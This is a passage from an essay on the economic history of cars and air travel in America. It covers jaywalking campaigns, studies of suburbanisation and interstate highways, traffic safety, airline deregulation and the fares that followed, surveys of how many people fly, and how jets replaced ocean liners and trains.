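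Fining pedestrians had not worked. They ignored painted crosswalks, and in Kansas City some women hit policemen with their parasols, so motor clubs and local safety councils turned to ridicule. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. In a 1921 safety campaign in Grand Rapids, Michigan, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking and that cutting corners had been acceptable only when traffic was horse-drawn. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown dressed as a jaywalker. By 1930 the word was in ordinary use, and most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles.

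Other historians say that Americans preferred to drive and got the streets they wanted. The Cincinnati vote fits either account. The "no" campaign was well funded, but 7 to 1 is a very wide margin, and most households in the city probably didn't yet own a car. Norton has stronger evidence on how attitudes changed, because newspapers, court rulings and safety posters show the meaning of "jaywalker" shifting over about 20 years. By either account, drivers won priority in the street at about the time they became a majority, and well before most American cities had motorways.

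### A model of the car and the suburb

Boston's suburbs already held 38% of its population in 1860, when people reached them by omnibus, railway or streetcar. Kopecky and Suen (2004), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Suburbanization and the Diffusion of the Automobile*, estimate how much cheaper cars, higher incomes and changing travel costs added to this older trend. They measure the spread of a city by its density gradient, b, in the formula

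D(x) = a × exp(−bx)

where D is the number of people per unit of land at distance x from the centre, and a is the density at the centre itself. A smaller b means a more spread-out city. The average for 41 large American cities was 0.83 in 1910, which means that density halved about every 0.8 miles. By 1970 it was 0.23, and density halved every 3 miles. The steepest fall in the gradient, 36%, came in the 1940s.

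In their model, the city is a circle, or the usable part of one, with every job at the centre. Each household decides how far out to live, how much land to rent, how far to travel for leisure, and whether to take the bus or buy a car. It has a limited budget and limited time:

c + q(x) × l + γ = w × m

m + ψ × (x + z) = 1

The household spends its income on goods (c), land (l, at a rent q that depends on the distance x) and a fixed cost of transport (γ). It earns this income by working for a share m of its time at wage w, and uses the rest of its time to commute x miles and travel z miles for leisure. Each mile takes time ψ. A bus user has a small γ and a large ψ. A car owner has a smaller ψ, but γ includes the price of the car.

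Rents fall with distance from the centre because people would not otherwise accept the longer journey. A household that moves out gets cheaper land but loses working time. High earners lose a smaller share of their income after transport costs, so they live further out. The model also has a single threshold of earning power. Everyone above it buys a car and lives in the outer ring, and everyone below it takes the bus and lives near the centre. As wages rise and cars get cheaper, more households cross the threshold and the city spreads.

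Kopecky and Suen took wages, car prices and fares from historical records. They chose the model's remaining values to match actual car ownership up to 1970 and density gradients up to 1940 as closely as possible. The model's gradients for 1950 to 1970 are therefore predictions.

| Year | Households with a car, actual | Households with a car, model | Density gradient, actual | Density gradient, model |
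|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 2% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1920 | 33% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 1940 | 44% (mid-1930s) | 43% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 1950 | 59% | 69% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 1960 | 77% | 71% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 1970 | 82% | 86% | 0.23 | 0.38 |

They conclude that the model accounts for 60% of suburbanisation between 1940 and 1970. The actual gradient fell from 0.61 to 0.23, and the model's 1970 value, 0.38, is 60% of the way from the first figure to the second. But the model's city was already too spread out in 1940, with a gradient of 0.56, so its gradient fell only 47% as much as the actual one.

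The 60% figure includes the effects of rising wages and population growth as well as the car. To separate the causes, Kopecky and Suen ran the model again with one factor at a time frozen at its 1910 level. With car prices frozen, only 22% of households own a car in 1970 and the gradient is 0.55. With wages frozen, 17% own one and the gradient is 0.63. Freezing population growth makes little difference. In the model, the main cause of suburbanisation was cheaper cars until 1950 and rising wages from 1950 to 1970, which fits the early fall in car prices.

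The model's split between these causes is less reliable than the overall direction of its results. In the model, public transport takes 79 minutes a mile in 1930 and 30 minutes in 1970, although most people can walk a mile in about 20. A car takes less than 4 minutes, so the model probably exaggerates what a household gained by buying one. The model also keeps every job downtown, whereas 30% of metropolitan jobs were already outside the central cities in 1950 and 45% were by 1970.

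The suburbanisation that the model doesn't account for must have other causes. One may be "white flight", in which white families left northern cities as black southerners moved in. The economist Leah Boustan estimated that it explains about 20% of the postwar trend. Crime, poor schools and high taxes in central cities may also have contributed, but Kopecky and Suen note that Canadian cities, with much less violent crime, spread out at a similar rate between 1950 and 1975.

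### The interstate highways as a natural experiment

Kopecky and Suen's model includes the amount of paved road per person but not motorways. As with paved roads in the 1920s, cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments often build motorways where people are already moving. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) avoids this problem by using a map drawn before most of the roads were built.

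In 1944 Congress ordered a plan for a national highway network to connect the main cities and industrial centres and to serve national defence. The law did not mention local commuting. The roads commissioner approved 37,324 miles of routes in 1947, but they received little federal money until 1956, when a new act enlarged the system to 41,000 miles and committed the federal government to paying 90% of the cost. Some cities got more routes in the 1947 plan because they lay between other large cities. If that was the only reason, the plan assigned highways almost at random with respect to suburban growth.

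Baum-Snow counted "rays", which are motorways running from within a mile of the central business district out to the suburbs. A highway that passes through a city counts as two rays. The 139 metropolitan areas he studied gained an average of 2.6 rays each between 1950 and 1990. He measured each city's population inside its 1950 boundaries, because many cities annexed their suburbs later.

The calculation first predicts the number of rays built from the number planned, with each planned ray adding about half a ray to the prediction. It then relates population change to the predicted number only, which leaves out highways that governments added in response to local growth. After allowing for the city's radius, changes in income and the growth of the whole metropolitan area, Baum-Snow concludes that each ray lowered the logarithm of the central city's population by about 0.09. Two rays lower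 it by 0.18, which is the source of the 18% per highway figure. Converted exactly, the loss is 16.5%, since exp(−0.18) is 0.835.

Between 1950 and 1990, the population inside the old central-city boundaries fell by 17%, from 44.7 million to 37.1 million. Baum-Snow estimates that without the interstates it would have grown by about 8%, to roughly 48 million. The metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72% in the same years. The old central cities' share of the metropolitan population fell from 48% to 23%, and would still have fallen to about 30% without the interstates. Baum-Snow attributes about a third of this relative decline to the highways.

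The effect took decades to build up, because houses last a long time and families move only occasionally. By 1970, 71% of the interstate mileage in these metropolitan areas was open, but the estimated effect on population was only about half of what it would be by 1990. Some of those who left were also getting away from the highways themselves. Brinkman and Lin (2024), in *Freeway Revolts!*, attribute a third of freeways' effect on central-city decline to worse quality of life nearby, partly because a freeway cuts a neighbourhood in two. That estimate comes from a model of Chicago alone.

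### Was the 1947 plan unrelated to later decline?

The natural experiment fails if the planners gave more highways to cities that were going to shrink anyway. Baum-Snow found that metropolitan areas that grew quickly in the 1940s ended up with more highways, as expected if governments responded to demand, but they had no more highways in the 1947 plan. Neither the share of non-white residents in 1950 nor the share of high school graduates predicted the number of planned rays. The number of planned rays also did not predict population changes between 1910 and 1950, before the highways existed (the estimate was −0.003 per ray). This last test is less reliable because many cities had expanded their boundaries by 1950 and he had no good way to correct for it.

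Baum-Snow (2019), in *Urban Transport Expansions and Changes in the Spatial Structure of US Cities*, repeated the exercise for the 100 largest metropolitan areas. Neither their growth before 1950 nor their mix of industries in 1940 predicted the plan. Larger central cities did get more planned highways, however, and the 2007 result depends heavily on a simple adjustment for the city's radius. The estimate is about 11% per ray with the adjustment, but only 3%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, without it. The adjustment is reasonable because a city with wide boundaries already contains some of its own suburbs and so loses fewer people across the city line.

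Other choices also change the estimated loss. Comparing cities only with others in the same part of the country gives about 10% per ray, and also controlling for the metropolitan area's 1950 population cuts this to 6.5%. The plan also predicts highways that served only the suburbs, and Baum-Snow calculates that this could inflate his main estimate of 12% by about 3 points. If the true loss per ray were 6% instead of 9%, central cities without the interstates would have roughly kept their 1950 population instead of growing by 8%.

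No test can rule out another cause that happened to begin after 1950 and to affect the cities with the most planned highways, but the checks on region and industry make this less likely. These checks are good evidence that highways drew people out of city centres, and weaker evidence of how many people they drew out.

In *Highway Penetration of Central Cities* (2008), Cox, Gordon and Redfearn say they think the estimate is implausibly large. They collected figures for 42 Western European cities, many of which had no motorway reaching the centre. Cities with a motorway to the centre lost 0.71% of their population a year between their peak and about 1990, and those without lost 0.79%. Cox and colleagues conclude that people leave city centres as they get richer and buy cars, whether or not a motorway reaches the centre. They add that, because households were shrinking, American central cities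 would have needed 40% more homes to grow by 8%.

Baum-Snow's *Reply to Cox, Gordon, and Redfearn's Comment* (2008) points out that the population within San Diego's 1950 boundaries grew by 72% over the next 40 years, and that 11 other cities in his sample grew by more than 8%. He also objects that the European comparison doesn't account for a city's area or when its motorways opened. Because the comparison measures each city from its peak population, which it can't later exceed, the fact that all 42 cities shrank proves little. The European figures do show that cities can decline without central motorways, but Baum-Snow's own estimate already attributes two-thirds of the relative decline to other causes.

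### Longer commutes and scattered jobs

Highways moved homes to the suburbs more than they moved jobs. Baum-Snow's 2019 study finds that, between 1960 and 2000, each new highway running out from a central city shifted 14–16% of the city's working residents to the suburbs but only 4–6% of its jobs. Central cities still lost much of their share of jobs, which fell from 61% to 34% across the 100 largest metropolitan areas over the same years. Trips that began and ended in the central city fell from 43% of commutes to 16%, while trips within the suburbs rose from 28% to 43%. By 2000 the typical commuter no longer travelled to or within the central city, which is one reason Cox and colleagues doubted that highways into the centre could matter so much.

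People also began to work further from home. In the median American county, the share of residents who worked in the county where they lived fell from 87% in 1970 to 71% in 2000, according to Redding's *Suburbanization in the United States 1970-2010* (2021). Redding analyses commuting with a gravity equation, in which the number of people who travel from one county to another depends on how attractive the first is to live in, how attractive the second is to work in, and how costly the journey is. This lets him trace a change in commuting to any of the three.

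Redding finds that cheaper and easier journeys explain most of the rise in commuting across county lines. This fits the growth of the interstates and the falling real cost of owning a car. But the shift of homes and jobs towards less crowded places owes more to changes in how attractive different counties were. These two causes can't be separated completely, because a new highway can make a place more attractive to employers or less pleasant to live in.

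### Traffic deaths and the wait for safety rules

By 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year, Norton says in *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible radio documentary. According to federal statistics, the death rate per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2011. Each mile of driving was getting safer long before there were federal rules for cars. But Americans drove so much more that traffic deaths rose from about 12 per 100,000 people in 1921 to about 26 in 1966.

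The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 allowed the federal government to set safety standards for new cars, 58 years after the Model T appeared and about 40 years after half of households had a car. The idea of regulating car design was much older, as Cincinnati had voted on compulsory speed governors in 1923. For the next four decades, safety campaigns concentrated on the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians.

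It is hard to say how many lives the 1966 law saved. Deaths per mile fell by about 3.2% a year in the 45 years before it and by about 3.5% a year in the 45 years after. The trend barely changed, so the fall since 1966 can't simply be credited to the law. The law may still have helped, because the earlier improvements in roads and driving might have run out without it.

Seat belts took even longer. Federal standards required them in new cars from 1968, and if cars with belts spread as quickly as cars with catalytic converters later did, most cars on the road had belts by the late 1970s. Yet only about one in seven Americans wore one in the early 1980s. In December 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear them, and by the mid-1990s New Hampshire was the only state without such a law for adults. About nine in ten people in front seats now wear a belt.

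## How air travel reached most people in rich countries

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights in December 1903. About 68 years later, half of American adults had flown on an airline at least once. But only 45% flew during 2025, so most American adults still don't fly in a given year. Fares fell for most of the twentieth century, both before and after the United States stopped regulating them in 1978, and economists disagree about how much of the later fall deregulation caused.

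### Flying boats and airmail

The Wrights' longest flight on that first day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Ten years later an engineer, P. E. Fansler, persuaded twelve businessmen in St. Petersburg, Florida, to put up $100 each for an airline across the bay to Tampa. Historians commonly treat this service, described in Provenzo's *The St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (1979), as the first scheduled passenger airline. From 1 January 1914 a flying boat made the 23-mile crossing in under half an hour, compared with three hours by steamer and twelve by train.

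A ticket cost $5, or about 22 cents a mile, when railways charged about 2 cents. The airline still carried 1,204 passengers in three months, but it closed when the tourists left and never reopened. Its backers had guaranteed it revenue of at least $50 a day in January and $25 a day after that.

A German airline that later became Lufthansa began flying passengers between Berlin and Weimar in 1919, according to Feller in the Historical Encyclopedia of American Business. American airlines grew out of airmail service. A 1925 act invited private carriers to bid for airmail routes, and later amendments let the Post Office pay them more than it expected to earn from the mail. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose (2014) credit these subsidies, along with a twelve-seat aeroplane that Ford introduced in 1926, with making wider passenger service possible.

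### What each step did to speed, safety and fares

Economists usually measure the price of flying as revenue per passenger-mile, which is what airlines earn from tickets divided by the miles their paying passengers fly. The fares from 1960 on come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Average Passenger Revenue per Passenger-Mile*. The earlier fares and the death rates are rounded from official American statistics for domestic flights. The table gives all fares in 2002 dollars, adjusted for changes in consumer prices.

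| Year | Leading airliner | Cruising speed (mph) | Fare per mile (2002 cents) | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Ford Trimotor | about 100 | 89 | 28 |
| 1940 | Douglas DC-3 | about 180 | 65 | 3 |
| 1950 | Douglas DC-6 | about 300 | 42 | 1 |
| 1960 | Boeing 707 | about 550 | 37 | 1 |
| 1975 | Jets of several types | about 550 | 26 | 0.1 |
| 2000 | Jets of several types | about 550 | 15 | under 0.1 |

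The DC-3 entered service in 1936 with 21 seats. It crossed the United States in about 17 hours, including stops for fuel. In 1929 the fastest public service had taken two days, with passengers flying by day and sleeping on trains at night. Airlines could cover more of their costs from tickets, because the DC-3 spread the expense of a flight over more seats. Some of the fall in fares in the 1930s came before the DC-3. The average fare halved from about 12 cents a mile in 1929 to 6 cents in 1932, as airlines tried to fill their planes during the Depression.

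The Second World War at first held back civil aviation, because the armed forces took about half of the airlines' aircraft in 1942. But it also provided most of what a bigger industry needed. The army trained more than 190,000 pilots, factories built about 10,000 military versions of the DC-3, and after the war the government gave about 500 surplus airfields to cities, counties and states. The war also sped up the development of large four-engined aircraft, and by 1950 four-engined airliners flew at about 300 miles an hour. Even in 1945, airliners were four times as fast as any other transport, according to *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945), a manufacturers' handbook from the Aircraft Industries Association of America. This is roughly true compared with the average speed of a train.

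The average ticket cost about 5 cents a mile in both 1940 and 1950, although other prices rose by 70% in between. It is uncertain how much of this relative fall in fares the war explains, because traffic was already growing fast in the late 1930s. According to Borenstein and Rose, American passenger numbers and passenger-miles grew by 14–16% a year between 1938 and 1977, doubling about every five years.

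Aviation's closest equivalent to the Model T as a first mass-market product is probably the coach ticket, since airlines sell journeys rather than aircraft. Capital Airlines began selling coach tickets in November 1948 for night flights between New York and Chicago, at 4 cents a mile, about a third below the standard fare. By that measure, the first span, from invention to mass-market product, lasted 45 years.

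Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic in October 1958. Jets cut a non-stop flight across the United States from about eight hours to between five and six, and ordinary airliners have not become faster since. Jets spread quickly partly because the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that controlled ticket prices, would not let an airline with older, slower planes charge less than a rival with new ones. Airlines therefore had to buy new aircraft to keep their passengers.

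Fares per mile fell by a quarter between 1960 and 1970, after inflation. Deaths per passenger-mile fell by about 90% between 1960 and 1975. Jet engines failed less often than piston engines, but air traffic controllers also got better radar in those years, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two on safety. Driving was still far more dangerous per mile than flying.

Deregulation in 1978 covered only fares and routes and left the safety rules in place. Borenstein and Rose find little evidence that economic regulation and safety affected each other much. Deregulation did not make travel faster, and many passengers now had to change planes at a hub airport. It is harder to say what happened to fares. The average air fare per mile was more than twice the intercity bus fare in 1960 and almost equal to it by 2001, but this comparison makes flying look slightly cheaper relative to the bus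 than it was, because long trips cost less per mile and people fly further than they ride buses.

### The American surveys

Airlines for America, the trade body of the main American airlines, publishes the longest series on how many people fly. *Air Travelers in America* (Heimlich and Jackson, 2017), a presentation by the trade body's chief economist and an executive of the polling company Ipsos, includes figures for 1971.

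| Year | Adults who had ever flown | Adults who flew that year | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 49% | 21% | Gallup |
| 1977 | 63% | 25% | Gallup |
| 1987 | 72% | 30% | Gallup |
| 1997 | 81% | 39% | Gallup |
| 2015 | 81% | 54% | Ipsos |
| 2017 | 88% | 48% | Ipsos |
| 2020 | 87% | 22% | Ipsos |
| 2025 | 87% | 45% | Ipsos |

The survey for 2025, which Ipsos ran in January 2026, also found that 65% of adults had flown in the past five years. Airlines for America's *Nearly Half of Americans Chose to Travel by Air in 2025* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of people with household incomes under $50,000 had flown at least once.

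Part of the apparent jump from 39% in 1997 to 54% in 2015 could come from a change in survey method. Gallup interviewed people by telephone until 1998. The trade body then stopped the survey and restarted it in late 2015 with Ipsos, which questions people online, and people who join online panels may well travel more than others. The 2016 sample came from online panels, not from a list of the whole population. The 2025 sample came partly from volunteers and partly from a panel that Ipsos recruits by post at randomly chosen addresses, giving a tablet to anyone without internet access.

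Gallup's polls are easier to compare over time because Gallup kept asking by telephone. Gallup's *Airline Satisfaction Remains High* (2007) reports that 43% of adults had flown in the past year, and that the share had usually been between 40% and 50% since 1999. So the rise since the 1970s is real, but the share of Americans who fly in a given year has hardly grown in a quarter of a century.

Airlines for America has sometimes announced higher figures than its current table shows. In March 2025, it announced in *For the First Time Ever* (2025) that a majority of Americans had flown during 2024, and that this had never happened before. In the current table, the share was only 46% in 2024 and had already reached 54% in 2015. For 2022, its *New Survey* (2023) gave 44%, but the current table gives 38%. The trade body may have recalculated the figures when it changed its panel. The table also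 shows the share of adults who had ever flown falling from 78% in 1989 to 74% in 1990, and from 90% in 2021 to 86% in 2023. These drops cannot reflect real life, because people who have flown cannot become people who never have, so differences of three or four points between single years mean little.

### Two dates for mass adoption

Most American adults had flown at least once by about 1972, 69 years after the Wrights' first flight. The same survey shows a majority flying within a single year only in 2015, and that figure is doubtful. If it is excluded, the survey has no year in which most adults flew.

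The gap arises because "ever flown" is a running total. Someone who took one trip in 1965 counts for life, and the share falls only when older people who have flown die and younger people who haven't take their place.

In 2025, 45% of adults flew, another 20% had last flown in the previous four years, 22% had last flown before that, and 13% had never flown. So 65% flew at least once between 2021 and 2025. If every adult had had an independent chance of flying each year equal to that year's survey figure, about 93% would have done so. The actual share was lower because most people who fly in one year also flew the year before.

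Even among those who fly, a few people take a large share of the trips. Heimlich and Jackson report that in 2016, 51% of adults took no air trips, 13% took one and 6% took nine or more. The average was 2.2 trips per adult, so the 6% took at least about a quarter of all trips.

Having ever flown is a much weaker test than owning a car, because a household that owned a car in 1926 probably used it most weeks. But flying every year is a strict test, since many people need to fly only for an occasional holiday or a family funeral. The five-year figure may be the fairest of the three, and it is well above half, but the trade body's series includes it only from 2021.

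### Fares before and after 1978

Congress gave the federal government control over airline fares and routes in 1938. The Civil Aeronautics Board then let no new national airline into the business for 40 years. In 1958 one airline carried at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines shared at least 90% on another 57.

Airlines that could not compete on price competed on service, mostly by adding flights. The carrier with the most flights on a route attracted a disproportionate share of the passengers, so each had a reason to add more, and the planes flew emptier. When the Civil Aeronautics Board raised fares to help profits, airlines spent the money on extra flights. By the early 1970s fewer than half of all seats were full. Federal rules did not apply to flights within a state, where fares could be much lower. In 1965 the lowest fare from Boston to Washington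 was $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter, in the same type of aircraft.

The US Civil Aeronautics Board began to approve discount fares in 1976, and American Airlines launched its "Super Saver" tickets the next year. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out federal control over fares and routes by 1983 and closed the Board soon afterwards.

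Fares were already falling before deregulation in 1978. Borenstein and Rose calculate that, after inflation, revenue per passenger-mile fell 2.1% a year between 1968 and 1978, 2.0% a year in the next decade and 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2011. Because the fall was no faster after deregulation than before, it is a mistake to credit deregulation with the whole fall since 1978. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation* does this when it attributes a 44.9% fall in real prices to the airlines' new freedom.

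Common Dreams' *Airline Deregulation* (2013), a critical opinion piece on a progressive news site, cites a 1990 study by Paul Dempsey which found that, after adjusting for energy prices, fares fell faster in the ten years before 1978 than in the ten years after. It also says that air travel grew by 500% in the 20 years before deregulation and only tripled in the 30 years after. The growth comparison proves little, because percentage growth slows as any market nears saturation. The fare comparison is more serious, but in the earlier decade airlines were still making the one-time switch from propeller aircraft to jets, and then from small jets to much larger ones. Once that was done, the fall in fares might have slowed even without deregulation.

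### What would fares have been under regulation?

The best-known estimates rely on a formula that the Board devised in the early 1970s. It based the fare for each distance on the industry's average costs, assuming a 12% return on investment and planes that were 55% full. The government has kept updating the formula for changes in airline costs, so it gives a rough idea of what a regulated fare would be today. In 2011 actual fares were about 26% below the formula's fares, which would have saved passengers about $31 billion that year.

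Borenstein and Rose do not trust their own estimate of the saving, because one problem could make it too low and two others could make it too high. It would be too low if competition forced airlines to cut their costs. The formula already includes those cuts, so it would underestimate how expensive a regulated industry would have been.

The larger of these concerns empty seats. Planes were 83% full in 2011, so each flight carried 51% more passengers than the formula assumes. If 80% of costs do not depend on the number of passengers, the cost per passenger falls to

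0.2 + 0.8/1.51 = 0.73

of its former level. A formula adjusted in this way would come out 27% lower, and the whole saving would disappear. The other concerns discounts. The formula gives the full coach fare, but the average coach passenger in 1977 already paid about 15% less. If that had continued, a regulated passenger would have paid 85% of the formula and an actual passenger paid 74%, which makes the saving about 13%.

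The adjustment for empty seats matters most, and whether to make it depends on why planes filled up. Regulation had been pushing the share of full seats down, while California's unregulated routes were more than 71% full in the early 1960s. Price competition therefore probably helped fill planes, in which case the adjustment removes too much. But passengers also lost some of their chance of having an empty seat beside them.

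Richards (2007), in *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?*, makes the strongest case that the savings were small or absent for two decades. For trips of different lengths, he divides the average fare by the formula fare and compares the ratio with its 1979 level. A higher ratio means that passengers paid more than they would have under the old structure.

| Length of trip (miles) | 1979 | 1988 | 2000 | 2005 |
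|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 250 | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 501–750 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Over 2,000 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| All trips | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

By this measure the average passenger gained nothing between 1979 and 2000. Short trips became much more expensive relative to the formula, and some long ones became cheaper. The gains came after 2001, when the September 11 attacks and a weak economy forced airlines to cut fares, at a loss of billions of dollars. Richards suspected that the savings would vanish when the airlines recovered.

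His method probably understates what deregulation did. The 1979 fares he starts from already reflected several years of looser control, and his formula absorbs any cost savings from competition. He replies that productivity rose mainly because aircraft got bigger in the early 1980s, and that it showed no lasting jump before 2002. Evidence on wages suggests that the cost savings his method misses were modest. Most estimates are that deregulation cut airline workers' pay by 10–15%. Labour made up 38% of costs in 1979, so lower pay would have cut costs by about 4–6%.

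The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Richards's ratios imply that fares, relative to the formula, were 16% lower in 2005 than in 1979, and Borenstein and Rose's figures give a similar 13% for 2011 after allowing for discounts. Deregulation may have lowered the average fare by about an eighth, but only after more than 20 years, and by less if planes would have filled up anyway. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in 2006 that a return to regulation would probably reverse the benefits to consumers.

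The average also doesn't show that airlines began charging very different prices on the same flight, which may have been the most important change for people who rarely flew. Cheap tickets required passengers to book early and stay over a Saturday night, which kept business travellers from buying them. By 2001 the standard deviation of fares on a typical route was almost three-quarters of the average fare, and this kind of price variation had more than doubled since 1979. In 2011, nearly a third of economy passengers paid more than the formula fare for their route.

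About half of American airline trips in the 1970s and 1980s were for business, compared with 25–30% in recent years. The share of adults who flew each year stayed between 22% and 27% from 1977 to 1984, then rose to 39% by 1997. Cheap tickets for leisure travellers probably helped, though incomes were also rising.

Almost half of American adults had flown by 1971, and nearly two-thirds by the year before the deregulation act, according to the survey series of John Heimlich, the trade body's chief economist. These figures do not support as sharp a break as he suggested in *Almost half of Americans now fly* (2017), where he told AirlineRatings that deregulation had opened up to the masses something once for a "privileged few".

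### Other rich countries and the rest of the world

Outside the United States, most governments owned their national airlines, and the airlines agreed on international fares among themselves, subject to government approval. The European Union did not fully open its market until the 1990s. Surveys show that people in other rich countries fly about as often as Americans or less. Tourism researcher Stefan Gössling and mathematician Andreas Humpe concluded in a 2020 article that almost half the people in industrialised countries fly each year. In Germany the figure is about 35%. Gössling explains in Lund University's *One percent of the world's population accounts for more than half of flying emissions* that he thinks even "almost half" is too high.

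Gössling and Humpe's best-known result is that 11% of the world's population flew in 2018, and at most 4% flew abroad. Airline statistics alone could not give them these figures, because airlines count passengers on flights, not individual people. Someone who flies from Lyon to Boston and back, changing in Paris each way, is counted as four passengers. They therefore combined industry totals with data from international organisations and national surveys of who flies. Many countries have no such surveys, so they had to make assumptions, which they describe as conservative.

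Airlines carried about 4.4 billion passengers in 2018, counting a person once for each flight. If 11% of the 7.6 billion people then alive flew that year, or some 840 million, they took about five flights each on average. The German broadcaster DW has used an older figure, that 3% of the world's population flies in a year. That looks too low, since it would be about 230 million people, and American adults who flew would make up half of them.

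Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the share of people who fly, but passenger totals are up to date. The International Air Transport Association's *Industry Statistics* lists 4.97 billion passengers for 2025, an estimated 5.00 billion for 2026 and a forecast of 5.11 billion for 2027. If people who fly still take about five flights a year, roughly 12% of the world's 8.2 billion people flew in 2025.

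The 12% estimate can be checked against a second IATA count, which treats a journey with connections as one trip. It puts the 2025 total at 4.27 billion trips, or about 2.1 billion return trips. At most 26% of the world could have flown, and only if nobody made more than one return trip. If everyone who flew had made four, as American air travellers did in Gallup's 2007 poll, the share would be about 6%. The 12% estimate lies between the two and corresponds to a little over two return trips per flyer.

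The total fell to 1.77 billion passengers during the pandemic, and growth has slowed since the recovery. In June 2026, IATA's *Middle East Disruptions High Fuel Prices Halve Airline Industry Profitability* (2026) forecast 5.1 billion passengers for the year. By December, IATA expected distance flown to rise by only 0.3% in 2026, with a fall of 16% for airlines in the Middle East. It also expected the average price of jet fuel to be 73% higher than in 2025 and ticket revenue per mile to be almost 10% higher. With consumer prices up 4.7%, real fares would be about 5% higher than in 2025.

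## What air travel changed

Most people, even in rich countries, fly a few times a year at most, so air travel did not change weekly routines the way the car did. It replaced ships and long-distance trains for people who were already travelling, and led many others to travel more. It also affected people who never fly, by making it easier for inventors, investors and scientists in distant cities to meet.

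### Ocean liners and long-distance trains

In the 1950s a liner took about four days to cross the North Atlantic, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Propeller airliners took 16 or 17 hours, and the jets that began flying the route in October 1958 took about 7. The Last Ocean Liners, an enthusiasts' website, reports nearly 1.2 million sea passengers in 1958, the liners' best year since the war. In 1959, 1.5 million people flew, almost two-thirds of the total, and within a decade the ships' share was below 5%. If the switch followed a logistic curve, a fall in the ships' share from half to 5% in ten years means that air travel took about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of passengers, a little longer than American railways took to replace steam locomotives.

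Air traffic was already growing quickly before jets arrived, so jets can't be the whole explanation for its growth. From July to September 1958, 466,893 people flew the North Atlantic, 35% more than a year earlier, according to airline figures in *North Atlantic Flights*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past. More than two-thirds flew economy. Including the previous quarter, about 830,000 people flew the route in six months, so planes and ships probably carried similar numbers that year. AirlineRatings' *Jets changed the world* dates air first overtaking sea to 1960, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 million who flew in 1959.

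More people flew the Atlantic after the war than even aviation officials had expected. In 1943 Edward Warner, vice-chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, suggested that 600 people a day might do so, or about 220,000 a year. Papers Past's *Air Transit* reported this as a "huge" estimate. Scheduled airlines carried 341,000 passengers across the Atlantic in 1951 and 1.9 million in 1961.

Most of the new air passengers were not former ship passengers. By the early 1960s, according to Time's *Shipping*, ships had lost a quarter of their 1957 traffic, or roughly 300,000 people a year. Airlines were carrying about 1.6 million more people a year than in 1951. Even if everyone who stopped sailing had flown instead, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase. If sea travel would otherwise have kept growing, the share would be larger. Even so, the Italian Line introduced a liner in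 1965, the *Michelangelo*, which had room for 1,775 passengers and stayed in service for ten years. One ocean liner, the *Queen Mary 2*, is still running.

American trains declined over a similar period. By official totals, airlines carried roughly a fifth of all air and rail passenger-miles in 1950, about 60% in 1960 and about 90% in 1970. By 1966 they carried more than trains and buses combined, according to government figures reproduced in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Pauly and Stipanicic, 2021). The New York Central railway ended the Twentieth Century Limited, its famous overnight train to Chicago, in December 1967. In 1971 Amtrak, a new company backed by the federal government, took over most of the remaining long-distance passenger trains.

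Cars as well as planes contributed to the decline in rail travel. Cars already accounted for more than four-fifths of travel between American cities in 1950, and the interstate highways opened in the same years that jets entered service. As on the Atlantic, most air travel was new travel rather than a replacement for existing trips. Rail travel fell by about 21 billion passenger-miles between 1950 and 1970, while air travel rose by about 100 billion.

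### International tourism

The United Nations tourism agency estimates that countries received about 25 million international tourists in 1950, 69 million in 1960, 166 million in 1970 and 1.46 billion in 2019. Arrivals grew by about 10% a year in the first 20 years and 4.5% a year in the next 49. They fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and have since returned to about the 2019 level.

These figures count everyone who stays at least one night in another country, so someone visiting three countries on one trip counts three times. They also include people who drive, and just under 60% of tourists arrived by air in 2019. The rapid growth of the 1950s came mostly before jets, when incomes and paid holidays were also increasing. Some of the new trips replaced holidays at home, such as a week at a British seaside resort. No natural experiment shows how much of this growth came from aviation,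 but economists have found such experiments for some of aviation's other effects.

### Jets and patents

Pauly and Stipanicic measured the effect of faster flights on the spread of ideas between American cities. They digitised the timetables of six airlines for 1951, 1956, 1961 and 1966, and worked out the fastest journey between each pair of 108 metropolitan areas, including any changes of plane.

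| Year | Fastest flight, New York to Los Angeles | Average fall in travel time since 1951, all pairs | Average fall, pairs over 2,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 10 h 20 min | – | – |
| 1956 | 8 h 30 min | 9% | about 9% |
| 1961 | 5 h 15 min | 17% | 29% |
| 1966 | 5 h 10 min | 29% | 41% |

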